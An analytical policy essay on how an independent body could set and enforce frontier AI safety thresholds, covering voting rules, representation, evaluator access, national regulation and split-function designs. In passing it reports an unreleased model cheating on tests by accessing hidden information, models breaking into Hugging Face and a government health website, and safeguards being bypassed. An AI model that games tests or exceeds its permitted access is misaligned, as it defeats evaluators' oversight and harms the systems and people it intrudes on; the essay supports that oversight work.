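Companies and charities have written standards together since the 1990s, in industries such as coffee, timber, clothing and diamonds. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reviewed 40 of these international schemes, drawing on research that began at Harvard Law School's human rights clinic in 2010. The researchers read more than 1,500 pages of the schemes' rules, interviewed hundreds of people and observed meetings. They concluded that the schemes are useful for learning, building trust and trying out ideas, but had failed to hold companies to account or protect people from abuse.

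Nearly all the schemes that disclosed who sat on their governing bodies included both companies and civil society groups, and 40% included governments. Only 13% included the people the scheme was meant to protect, such as farm workers, and none gave them a majority. Civil society groups had less money and staff than the companies, and reforms needed the companies' votes. Some of the groups eventually left, which strengthened the companies' position.

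Enforcement was weak too. Of the 18 schemes that could discipline members, 11 named those they had suspended or expelled. In the worst cases, companies withdrew rather than fix a problem. In the previous five years, only five of the 20 oldest schemes had directly measured their effect on the people concerned.

MSI Integrity also found that schemes' names and mission statements could mislead. More than three-quarters of the schemes used words like "fair", "responsible" or "sustainable" in them. Yet of eight prominent supply-chain schemes, only one required companies to pay a living wage by a fixed date. An AI body could easily mislead people in the same way if it certified that a lab had reported its tests properly and customers took the certificate to mean that the model was safe.

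These findings are worrying, but they don't settle the question for AI. Most of the schemes cover farming, mining or consumer goods, where inspectors have to find abuses on thousands of sites, and only one was specific to technology. A few frontier labs would be much easier to monitor. The researchers relied mostly on the schemes' own documents and had no comparison group, so they can't say how workers would have fared without the schemes. MSI Integrity had also decided by then to promote companies that workers and communities control, and it held the schemes to a high standard. *Rethinking MSIs*, a response from the Harvard Human Rights Clinic, where the research began, resists the idea that it is time to abandon the schemes.

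The most relevant finding is about who was missing. A scheme for clothing factories can at least identify the workers and consult them, but the people a future AI-assisted cyber attack will harm don't know it yet, so they can't elect a representative or complain beforehand.

### Twenty-one seats

A member's influence depends on the voting rule. Suppose a body has 21 members, seven each from labs, states and civil society, and is considering three rules for adopting a threshold.

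| Rule | Smallest number that can pass it | Smallest number that can block it | Can two united groups outvote the third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 11 | 11 | Yes, with 3 votes to spare |
| Two-thirds | 14 | 8 | Yes, but only if nobody defects |
| Majority of each group | 12 (4 + 4 + 4) | 4 from the same group | No |

The blocking numbers follow from the total votes and the passing threshold. If a proposal needs 14 of 21 votes, 8 members can block it, because only 13 votes are left.

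Suppose each lab requires extra safeguards once a model solves 70% of the tasks on a hacking test. States and civil society propose lowering the threshold to 50%, and all seven labs object.

A proposal to change the 70% threshold starts with 14 of the 21 votes. Under a simple majority, the labs would have to persuade four of the other members to block it. Under a two-thirds rule, they need to persuade only one, most likely a government with a leading lab at home, and the proposal would fail with 13 votes, or 62%. If the proposal needs a majority of each group, four labs can block it even if the other three labs and everybody else, 17 members in all, vote for it.

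The strict rules look much better if the 50% threshold is already in force and the labs want to go back to 70%. The labs then need four allies under a simple majority, seven under a two-thirds rule, and four states plus four civil society members under the group rule. A demanding rule therefore protects whatever is already in force. At present that is the labs' own thresholds, and a blocked vote leaves them in place.

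A law could change this by specifying what happens if the vote fails. If a regulator's own, stricter threshold applied after a year without agreement, the labs would have a reason to compromise. The EU's AI Act put the labs under similar pressure during the drafting of the Code.

The group rule is still the one labs are most likely to accept, and ICANN uses something close to it. According to ICANN (2009), the council that makes policy for generic domain endings has three members from registries, three from registrars, six from other commercial interests, six from non-commercial groups and three appointed by the nominating committee, one of whom has no vote. ISPCP, which represents internet service providers at ICANN, explains that the council is split into two houses so that no single interest group can dominate. The house for registries and registrars has 7 votes, and the house for everyone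 else has 13. A new policy needs at least a majority in each house, so four members of the smaller house can block it, just as four labs could.

Civil society would have the same veto. Four members who wanted a moratorium on frontier models could reject every threshold as too weak, and the labs would keep using their own. Scharpf describes this trade-off in national constitutions, where adding safeguards against abuse gives more players a veto and reduces the government's capacity to act.

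The labs would not always vote together. A lab that already met the 50% threshold might support the threshold because it would slow a rival. Four labs that sell closed models could use the group rule to block any allowance for open-weight developers.

The body would need to use the same voting rule for thresholds and test procedures. If 11 votes were enough to change a procedure, states and civil society could give models a second attempt at each task, which would in effect lower the threshold without a vote on it. If the test already allowed two attempts, the labs and four allies could cut it to one, which would in effect raise the threshold.

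### Who speaks for civil society

MSI Integrity found that "civil society" often has no clear boundaries, and they are even less clear in AI. Defining it as nonprofit organisations would admit the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that represents the labs. Third-party evaluators such as METR are independent, but they need access to the labs' models and often come from the same small group of experts. Charities that work on catastrophic risk may depend on donors who own shares in a lab. Trade unions, consumer groups and disability organisations have none of these ties, but few employ anyone who can debate technical details such as token budgets.

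These groups also want different things. A charity worried about extinction may want strict limits on the most capable models, while a digital rights group may think the same limits favor the biggest companies. Seven seats can't cover every view, so whoever fills them will largely decide which views are presented as those of "civil society".

The body could let the organisations elect their own members, as ICANN's stakeholder groups do. This favours groups with time for meetings, and someone still has to approve the voters. A nominating committee could pick people for their knowledge and independence, but critics would ask who had picked the committee. The body could also choose some members by lot from the public and pay them for their time, as with a jury. They would be free of lobbying at the start but would depend heavily on the staff's explanations.

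Funding rules would help under any of these methods. The body could require candidates to disclose their funding, and reserve civil society seats for people who get no more than a small share of it from labs or labs' major shareholders. Evaluators could advise on tests but not vote on thresholds. This would also protect them, because a tester who had voted for a strict threshold would find it harder to convince a lab that the test result was neutral.

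### Room for poorer countries

If the body divided its seven state seats in the same proportions as ITU's council, Africa and Asia-Australasia would have two each, and the other three regions one each. The United States would share its seat with Brazil, Canada, Mexico and the rest of the Americas. If the United States always held that seat, Latin America would never have a vote. If the seat rotated, the government with power over most of the leading labs would often not have one. Permanent seats for the United States and China would solve that problem but leave only five for all other countries.

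Poorer countries have reasons to be wary of a body that rich ones design. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), a review by the operator of Germany's .de domain, reports that many developing countries, particularly in Africa, regard the Global Partnership on AI as a Western instrument and fear "digital neo-colonialism". The partnership works under the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, though its own 47 members include India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia.

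A seat has limited value to a government that lacks the resources to prepare for the meeting. MSI Integrity noted that participating in technical schemes takes money, expertise and time, which groups from poorer countries often lack. ICANN shows that travel grants and translation can make participants more confident, but an evaluation body would have to spend more, because delegates would need staff who can read a test report and some computing power to check one. Delegates might also want tests that rich countries neglect, such as tests of whether a model's safeguards still work in Swahili or Hausa.

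Regional groups could share that cost. For example, several African countries could fund one team of evaluators to advise all their delegates. Kenya, the only African member of the Network, is an obvious place to start. This would give the countries better arguments but not more power over a lab, because few of them could offer or withhold a large market.

### If Washington or Beijing stays away

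Without the United States, the body would lack the government with legal power over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, along with that government's classified knowledge of weapons. American labs could still join voluntarily, but their government might forbid them to hand over a model.

Without China, the body could still reach most of the leading labs, but those labs could always argue that thresholds should be weaker because any delay helps Chinese rivals. That argument is weak against reporting requirements, since recording the number of attempts doesn't delay a release. The body would also have no influence over Chinese open-weight models, which anyone in its member countries can download.

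Neither the US nor China looks likely to join soon. DENIC reports that Michael Kratsios of the White House dismissed the UN's dialogue on AI as a "bureaucratic monster" at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and that China is promoting the world AI organisation it proposed in 2025. DENIC also counts seven forums on AI governance, most with few links to the others. ITU is one of the few organisations that both countries still help run, and each won a seat on its council in November.

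On Buchanan and Keohane's account, the body could be legitimate even if China or the United States refused to join. They hold that an undemocratic government's consent confers no legitimacy, so China's refusal would not make the body illegitimate. A refusal by the United States would count against the body, but not decisively, because they allow that a few democracies may choose to stay out. They also point out that a democracy's opposition would hardly discredit an institution that was trying to stop it from waging an unjust war. By analogy, if a threshold would restrain a country's labs, that country's objections deserve a hearing but don't prove the threshold illegitimate.

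The analogy is weak because the two sides often disagree about whether a threshold is reasonable. The theory also leaves out more than a billion Chinese people whom frontier AI will affect. The body would have no good way to learn their views. Independent groups have little room to organise in China, so it would be hard to fill a civil society seat from there. Chinese scientists could join the technical committees in a personal capacity, if their government let them.

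Scharpf suggests that when European Union members can't agree, a group of willing states should be able to adopt common rules that apply only to themselves. If an AI body took this approach, its thresholds would have a good claim to legitimacy inside the group. But a lab outside the group could still release a model that harms the people the thresholds were meant to protect.

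## What would make labs open their models and accept the results

A standards body can't apply a threshold to a model that nobody outside the lab has tested, however fairly it shares out its seats. At present, the lab decides who tests its models. If it gives an evaluator four days with a version that refuses every dangerous request, the score will mostly measure the refusals.

### What an evaluator needs to see

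Evaluators need access to a model before its release, when a bad result can still hold it back. They also need a version without safeguards, because a model's refusal to plan an attack gives little sign of whether it could plan one, and AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested.

Internal records also matter, including transcripts of earlier tests, the lab's monitoring logs, and the chains of thought in which a model writes out its reasoning. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing, so an evaluator who saw only the finished product would have missed it.

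Labs have good reasons to guard all this. A trained model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in outside evaluation, cites a 2024 estimate that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Evaluators also have secrets, such as their held-out questions.

People who rely on a result should know how much the evaluator saw. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this:

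- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly speak about one particular system.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At the top level, auditors could rule out any deception by the company that would change their conclusions.

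Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading labs. A body that enforced a threshold today would therefore have to take some things on trust, such as whether the lab released the same model that the body tested. They add that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because labs keep changing their models and the software around them. They want a finding to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind it stop being true.

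### Access by contract

Labs usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and labs can influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluations. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. But Dave Kasten of the nonprofit Palisade Research told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. OpenAI named its first four "embedded assessors" on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the abilities, behaviour or inner workings of models.

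Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its contract in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and read raw chains of thought, selected internal tests and many old transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant further access. It can also request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI covers the computing costs, but Transluce takes no payment. Transluce acknowledges that its staff don't have employee-level access, and promises to report which requests OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

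During Apollo's four-month pilot, OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. OpenAI is right that no standards exist, and a shared body could write them.

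In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) is pleased with the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but concludes that the pilot doesn't fulfill Sam Altman's promise.

Labs and evaluators have also disagreed about who controls the reports. Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control by the lab. As late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control, according to Reuters' sources in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew decided what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports.

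### What evaluators manage on these terms

Evaluators have still learned a good deal. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information, and they approved which of that information METR could disclose. METR also found that an unreleased OpenAI model had repeatedly cheated on hard tests by accessing hidden information (Business Standard, *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*).

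The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was harder. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

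They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also said that their drafting, editing and redaction had been influenced by a worry that the report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. That worry could shape the report without any threat from OpenAI. Labs can also ask for specific cuts. METR (2025) disclosed one in its review of how OpenAI had assessed gpt-oss, an open-weight model. The review had described how a draft changed after METR asked for clearer criteria about thresholds, and OpenAI had the reference removed because it treats drafts as confidential. The cut didn't change the conclusions, but it removed some evidence of how a lab responds to criticism of its thresholds.

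Access to models can influence evaluators much as payment would. METR accepts no money for its risk assessments, but labs give it access to models and free use of them, and it wrote in one report that this encourages "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, as saying that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

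Anthropic's first embedded evaluator has a financial conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and will pay for the work directly. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

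Evaluators have tried to write better terms themselves. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that also publishes AEF-1, released an open letter that more than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed by October. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for:

1. Evaluators that no frontier lab owns or governs, that have no other significant business with one, and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings.
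2. Several evaluation organisations at each lab, which can say openly where they disagree.
3. Publication of methods, findings and terms, with redaction only for a limited time and for specific reasons such as security.
4. Protection from lawsuits and loss of funding after an unflattering report.
5. Access equal to that of the lab's own highly privileged employees.

Transluce's pilot meets the condition on payment and partly meets the one on openness, but it does not meet the one on access. Accenture's other business with Anthropic appears to break the first condition.

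The signatories include people who run evaluation organisations and would benefit from more access and secure funding. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the Forum's members aren't independent, because they share funders from the effective altruism movement and exchange staff with the labs. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs at a lab and pending job offers.

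Stricter rules on past employment would shrink a field that has only a few dozen organisations, and METR already struggles to hire. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to answer, because an evaluator would still hope to be invited back after disclosing that interest.

A shared body could do more than a disclosure form to reduce evaluators' dependence on the labs they assess. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. If the body held the pool and chose the evaluator for each model, an evaluator's next job would no longer depend on the lab it had just criticised.

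The body would find it harder to protect the lab's own staff. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe the reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to be frank in an interview.

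### Four kinds of pressure

A lab that dislikes the letter's conditions can ignore them. Governments have more influence, but most haven't yet decided how to use it.

| | Status on 5 December 2026 | Outside evaluation | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with six signatories | Signatories hire an auditor by 31 December | Each company |
| California | Two laws signed, broader duties recommended | Recommended as a duty | The state, if legislators agree |
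| Australia | Announced, with no draft law | Planned as a duty | Undecided |
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since 2 August 2026 | The Commission can evaluate models itself | Mostly each developer, within the Code |

#### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page text in which the companies promise to monitor their models, set up a team to check that the controls work, and bring in outside reviewers. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reported that it carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results.

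The White House added deadlines on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls". Six companies could each set different standards and still meet that deadline, and an auditor hired in December may have to rely on the client to say what to audit against.

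A shared body would be well suited to fill this gap, since the companies have already accepted the principle of an audit and lack only a common checklist. But a new body that includes states and civil society is very unlikely to be ready by the end of January. The labs' own Standards Authority might be ready if it launches in time.

The Accord could gain force indirectly. Voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that never signed, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, vice chair of Trump's AI task force, has suggested that auditors report to company boards while officials keep the power to check compliance and pursue enforcement.

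The US government has also held models back without a law. It asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, although it had no specific authority or concrete threshold for blocking a model, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. In late June it told OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6. Altman told staff that officials would approve customers one by one, according to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026).

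Newsday (2026) reported that an executive order in June provided for voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. But the framework behind it is confidential, and in September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). So the government with the most influence over American labs may be using a standard that outsiders can't read. The labs have complied with the government so far, but another president could make different requests.

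#### California

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws in September that mainly deal with the people who check AI models. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

Random Lengths News reports that under expert recommendations Newsom released on 18 November, the state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Legislators would have to turn these proposals into law. California has an advantage over most governments because several of the leading labs have their headquarters there. Its attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss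 of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.

Under the recommendations, labs would no longer control the standard, but someone still has to write it. Jerry McNerney, the California state senator behind SB 813, has called on nations and AI companies to create standards committees, so California might welcome a standard written by a shared body. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. That is a reason to write the minimum requirements carefully and to keep some more ambitious evaluations voluntary.

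#### Australia

Australia's plan came after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. The government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. The new rules would cover every frontier company that wants to operate in the country, with "significant penalties" for breaking them, according to Piper Alderman. Labs would have to report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

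The government hasn't said whose standards those would be, what an independent evaluation must include or when the duties would begin. A country without a leading lab has more reason to borrow a test procedure that other countries use than to invent one, so this may be the easiest of the four places for a shared body's work to become law.

An Australian parliamentary committee has also suggested limiting the use of a lab's voluntary incident disclosures in enforcement against it. That could make labs more willing to share bad results, though it might also let a careless lab avoid a penalty by disclosing the incident early. The announcement did not include this idea, but the government has accepted a separate recommendation to explore something similar.

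#### The EU AI Act

Of the four, only the European Commission can currently fine frontier developers that refuse access. Under the AI Act it can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself or through independent experts, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds that include refusing it access to a model.

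A lab with a turnover of €40 billion, a quarter of it from the EU, could be fined at most €1.2 billion (3% of 40). Exclusion from the EU would cost it about €830 million a month in lost sales (10 ÷ 12), so after about six weeks the lost sales would exceed the fine. But exclusion would also take the model away from European hospitals and businesses, and a lab might doubt that the Commission would go that far. A small developer with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of a year's sales.

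The Commission therefore has the power to get a model tested, but the Act does not set out a common testing procedure, and the Code lets each developer set its own thresholds. A shared body could supply a procedure, and the Commission could adopt that procedure when it next revises the Code.

### Can a market do the work of the root?

California could act against labs on its own territory, but Australia and the EU mostly depend on labs wanting customers there. Market access is a weaker tool than ICANN's control of the internet's root zone, because a model excluded from Europe still works elsewhere.

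This pressure affects foreign labs only if they want to sell in the countries applying it. FINRA can make membership compulsory because a broker needs American customers, but a Chinese lab with a large market at home may not need European customers. Evaluators can still test some of these models without the lab's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 with "no company involvement". Such tests can warn users, but they happen after release and without access to the lab's internal records.

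Labs would find it harder to ignore standards backed by a larger market. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, says a coalition of mid-sized countries could pool its economic influence with California's to persuade the largest AI companies to follow common safety guidelines. O'Shaughnessy thinks an international framework will be very hard to build until the United States has a domestic one. A bill in Congress, the Frontier Act, would put testing requirements into federal law, but as of October supporters were still asking for a committee vote.

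Evaluators have almost complete access to an open-weight model after release, but the threat to withhold a market loses most of its force once the files are public. A threshold would have to apply before release to have much effect. METR's review of gpt-oss is a modest precedent, because OpenAI let outsiders criticise its method for estimating the worst that a modified version could do, and published which recommendations it had followed and why. But OpenAI did that voluntarily, and a developer with no business in the countries that required such a review could skip it.

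Market access gives the least leverage over models that a lab uses only internally, because there is no product to keep off the market. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing. Fortune (2026) pointed out that no independent institution would have discovered the incident if the companies involved had kept quiet. The AI Act doesn't cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also treats a model used for purely internal processes as not on the market if it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights.

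A regulator could get round part of this by attaching the condition to the company. To sell any model in the territory, a lab would have to let auditors examine all its most capable models, released or not. Brundage and colleagues argue for company-wide audits. METR's risk report also covered whole companies and was meant to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a release was coming. Governments could set the same condition for their contracts, which Brundage and colleagues propose using to encourage audits.

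That would work on a lab that earns a lot from its older models. It would work less well on one that was willing to lose some sales to keep its best model for research. Labs have a growing reason to do this, because a model that speeds up their own work may be worth more to them kept in-house than sold. The Californian experts want the state to be able to cap the use of AI to build its successors. Such a cap would need inspectors with a legal right to enter the lab, and for most of the leading labs only California or the federal government could grant that right.

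## Designs that divide the work among several bodies

A law that lets inspectors into a lab doesn't settle what they should test for, who pays them or who reads their report. If one organisation handled all of this, anyone who captured it would control the whole system. Several proposals from 2026 therefore divide the work, so that the people who decide what makes a model dangerous don't run the tests, and the testers don't depend on a lab for future work.

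### Three functions, three budgets

In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations published a design by Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at NIST, and Kat Duffy, a specialist in technology policy. They were answering Hassabis's proposal for an industry-funded regulator, and thought that such a body could work if it kept three functions apart from the start:

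- Specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean. "No dollar generated by an AI company" may pay for them.
- Infrastructure is the shared equipment and software for running tests. Labs may pay for it, for instance through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that maintains AI benchmarks.
- Evaluation is the testing itself. Institutions with a record of serving the public would do it, such as the research organisation RAND, which handles classified work, paired with a civil liberties group.

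The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, founded by labs, would instead do most of the work itself. It would write rules, certify auditors and perhaps test models.

If labs pay for the infrastructure, engineers on the project could make every model look safer without changing the specifications, for example by setting a low default token limit in the test software. The specification body would therefore have to approve the software's default settings as well as the definitions.

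The design also gives none of the three groups the job of deciding what happens to a model that fails. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy acknowledge that nothing yet turns test findings into changes in how companies release their systems.

### How far the split helps

The article lists five problems for any regulator of this type: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. The split helps most with independence, since labs can't pay for the rules that bind them. But neutral money is hard to find, because governments and some charities' donors have their own interests in the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes one candidate, a federally funded laboratory that would develop evaluation methods and benchmarks and could compete with industry for staff.

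Giving testing to a separate organisation could make access to models harder to get, because an organisation that only runs tests has little to bargain with. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose a single agreement covering several years of funding and access to models, including unreleased ones, so that a lab couldn't quietly withdraw either one. This is a good idea for labs that sign, but a lab that refused would face no penalty unless a law provided one.

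The split also spreads a small number of experts over more organisations. The article suggests that labs lend engineers to the infrastructure project, and that governments pay for students' training in return for their working for a time as evaluators. The training scheme would take years to produce many evaluators.

Shared equipment would make results comparable, but it can't show whether a test measures the right thing. The article recommends certifying a lab's processes and its continuous monitoring instead of a single model at one moment, and admitting that early results are provisional. That suits models that change every few weeks. But a lab with excellent processes can still build a dangerous model, so a regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs a result for that model.

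The proposal reserves seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protects money for tests of privacy and other rights, on the expectation that allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea will be reluctant to accept an American body funded by industry. These measures do nothing for countries outside the alliance. Dividing the work helps least with national security, which needs its own arrangements for secrecy.

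### The credit-rating comparison

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* compares labs that pay for their own evaluations with the banks that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A rating tells investors how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors bought the ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began charging the companies whose debt they rated. Banks later packaged thousands of mortgages into securities and asked for the top rating, AAA. According to the paper, a bank that couldn't get an AAA from one agency went to another. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

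Shopping around can produce bad results even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each of three evaluators has a 20% chance of missing this. If somebody else picks one evaluator, the model passes 20% of the time. If the lab can hire all three and show regulators the most favourable report, the model fails only when all three notice the danger. Assuming their errors are independent, it passes with probability

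1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

or almost half the time. A rule that labs must register each evaluation before it starts, and disclose every result, would remove most of this advantage.

The comparison with rating agencies is imperfect. They rated huge numbers of securities for a few large banks, and an AAA rating was very valuable because regulations let many investors buy only highly rated securities. A favourable AI evaluation is less valuable today, but that is changing. Under a pilot programme that Connecticut passed in May 2026, passing verification can give a company some help if it is sued over the verified system. As passing becomes more valuable in law, labs gain more from choosing a lenient evaluator.

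In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to structured securities, so that banks couldn't choose their own. The final law replaced the board with a study, and the SEC never created it. By then the agencies had a profitable business to defend. AI evaluators are mostly small nonprofits, so lawmakers may find it easier to have a board assign evaluators to labs now than after a few big auditing firms have entered the market.

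### Who pays, licenses and assigns the evaluators

The most detailed plan for this reform is in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. A verification organisation, in this plan, is a licensed private evaluator of the sort that California's SB 813 provides for. Legislators would compel AI companies to pay fees in advance into a common fund, and a fund administrator would hand out the work:

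1. Evaluators bid by submitting a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need.
2. A committee with fixed terms rejects bids that are technically inadequate, and compares prices only among the rest.
3. The company can object to the chosen evaluator if it can document a conflict of interest or a lack of skill. It can't pick a replacement.
4. The fund pays when the evaluator reaches agreed milestones, such as handing over its evidence. Neither a pass nor a long list of faults earns more.

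A separate oversight body would license evaluators for particular kinds of work and recheck a sample of their past jobs, but would not evaluate models itself. If a lab withheld information, the evaluator could report insufficient evidence, and the lab would not pass.

American drug companies have paid compulsory fees toward the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products since 1992, and the agency still decides whether to approve each drug. Critics think the fees have made it too anxious to meet the industry's deadlines. If AI labs paid into a pooled fund, no lab could use its fees to reward a particular evaluator, but the industry could still press for speed.

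The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect the fees and assign the audits. Setting up one body would be simpler than setting up several, but whoever captured it would control all three jobs. Companies would choose whether to join the fee scheme, which makes it easier to start but also easier for them to leave.

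A draft federal bill from June 2026 would have given the job of licensing evaluators to CAISSI, the government's own testing centre. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre would have moved out of NIST but stayed within the Commerce Department. Unless it gave up its own testing, it would have been licensing organisations that do the same work. The bill would also have protected licensed evaluators from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct. This would have let a small nonprofit report bad news about a very rich company, but it would also have protected careless evaluators.

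### Who can say no?

An evaluator can report a danger to a lab in which nobody has the job of acting on it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want every lab to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the lab can stop a system, and who answers for approving it?
- Who outside checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

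They accept an answer if it gives a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that the lab has used or tested under outside observation. They also accept a lab's statement that it has never stopped or tested anything.

An independent body of five to seven members would judge the answers and publish which ones passed. No member could come from a lab or investment fund whose answers the body judges. Labs and investors would pay for it through a levy, with none contributing more than 20% of the total. That cap requires at least five contributors, so the three founders of the Standards Authority couldn't fund such a body alone. The body would publish its first judgements within eight weeks of the deadline, and close after two years if no lab or fund had taken part.

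The body would never look at a model, so it would need no access, no clearances and very little money. But a lab could therefore give perfect answers and still release a dangerous model. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the scheme only a start. They also disclose that three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, and the proposal would presumably help to sell such tools. The questions are still useful for any design that involves several organisations, because it can easily become unclear which one is responsible for what.

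### Accounting standards that governments adopt

If a private body writes a specification, some government has to turn it into law before it can bind an unwilling lab. Accounting has a long record of this. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private organisation in London, writes rules for how companies report their finances, and in 2002 the EU decided to require them in the group accounts of listed companies. IAS Plus' *IASB due process*, IFRS Foundation's *How we set IFRS Standards* and EY's *IFRS accounting standards adopted by the European Union* (2026) between them describe the route from draft to law:

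1. The board researches a problem and may publish a discussion paper, if a simple majority of its members agree.
2. It consults its trustees, an advisory council and a forum of national standard-setters, then publishes a draft for public comment.
3. It studies the comments, revises the draft and issues the standard.
4. A private European advisory group, EFRAG, advises the European Commission on whether to adopt it.
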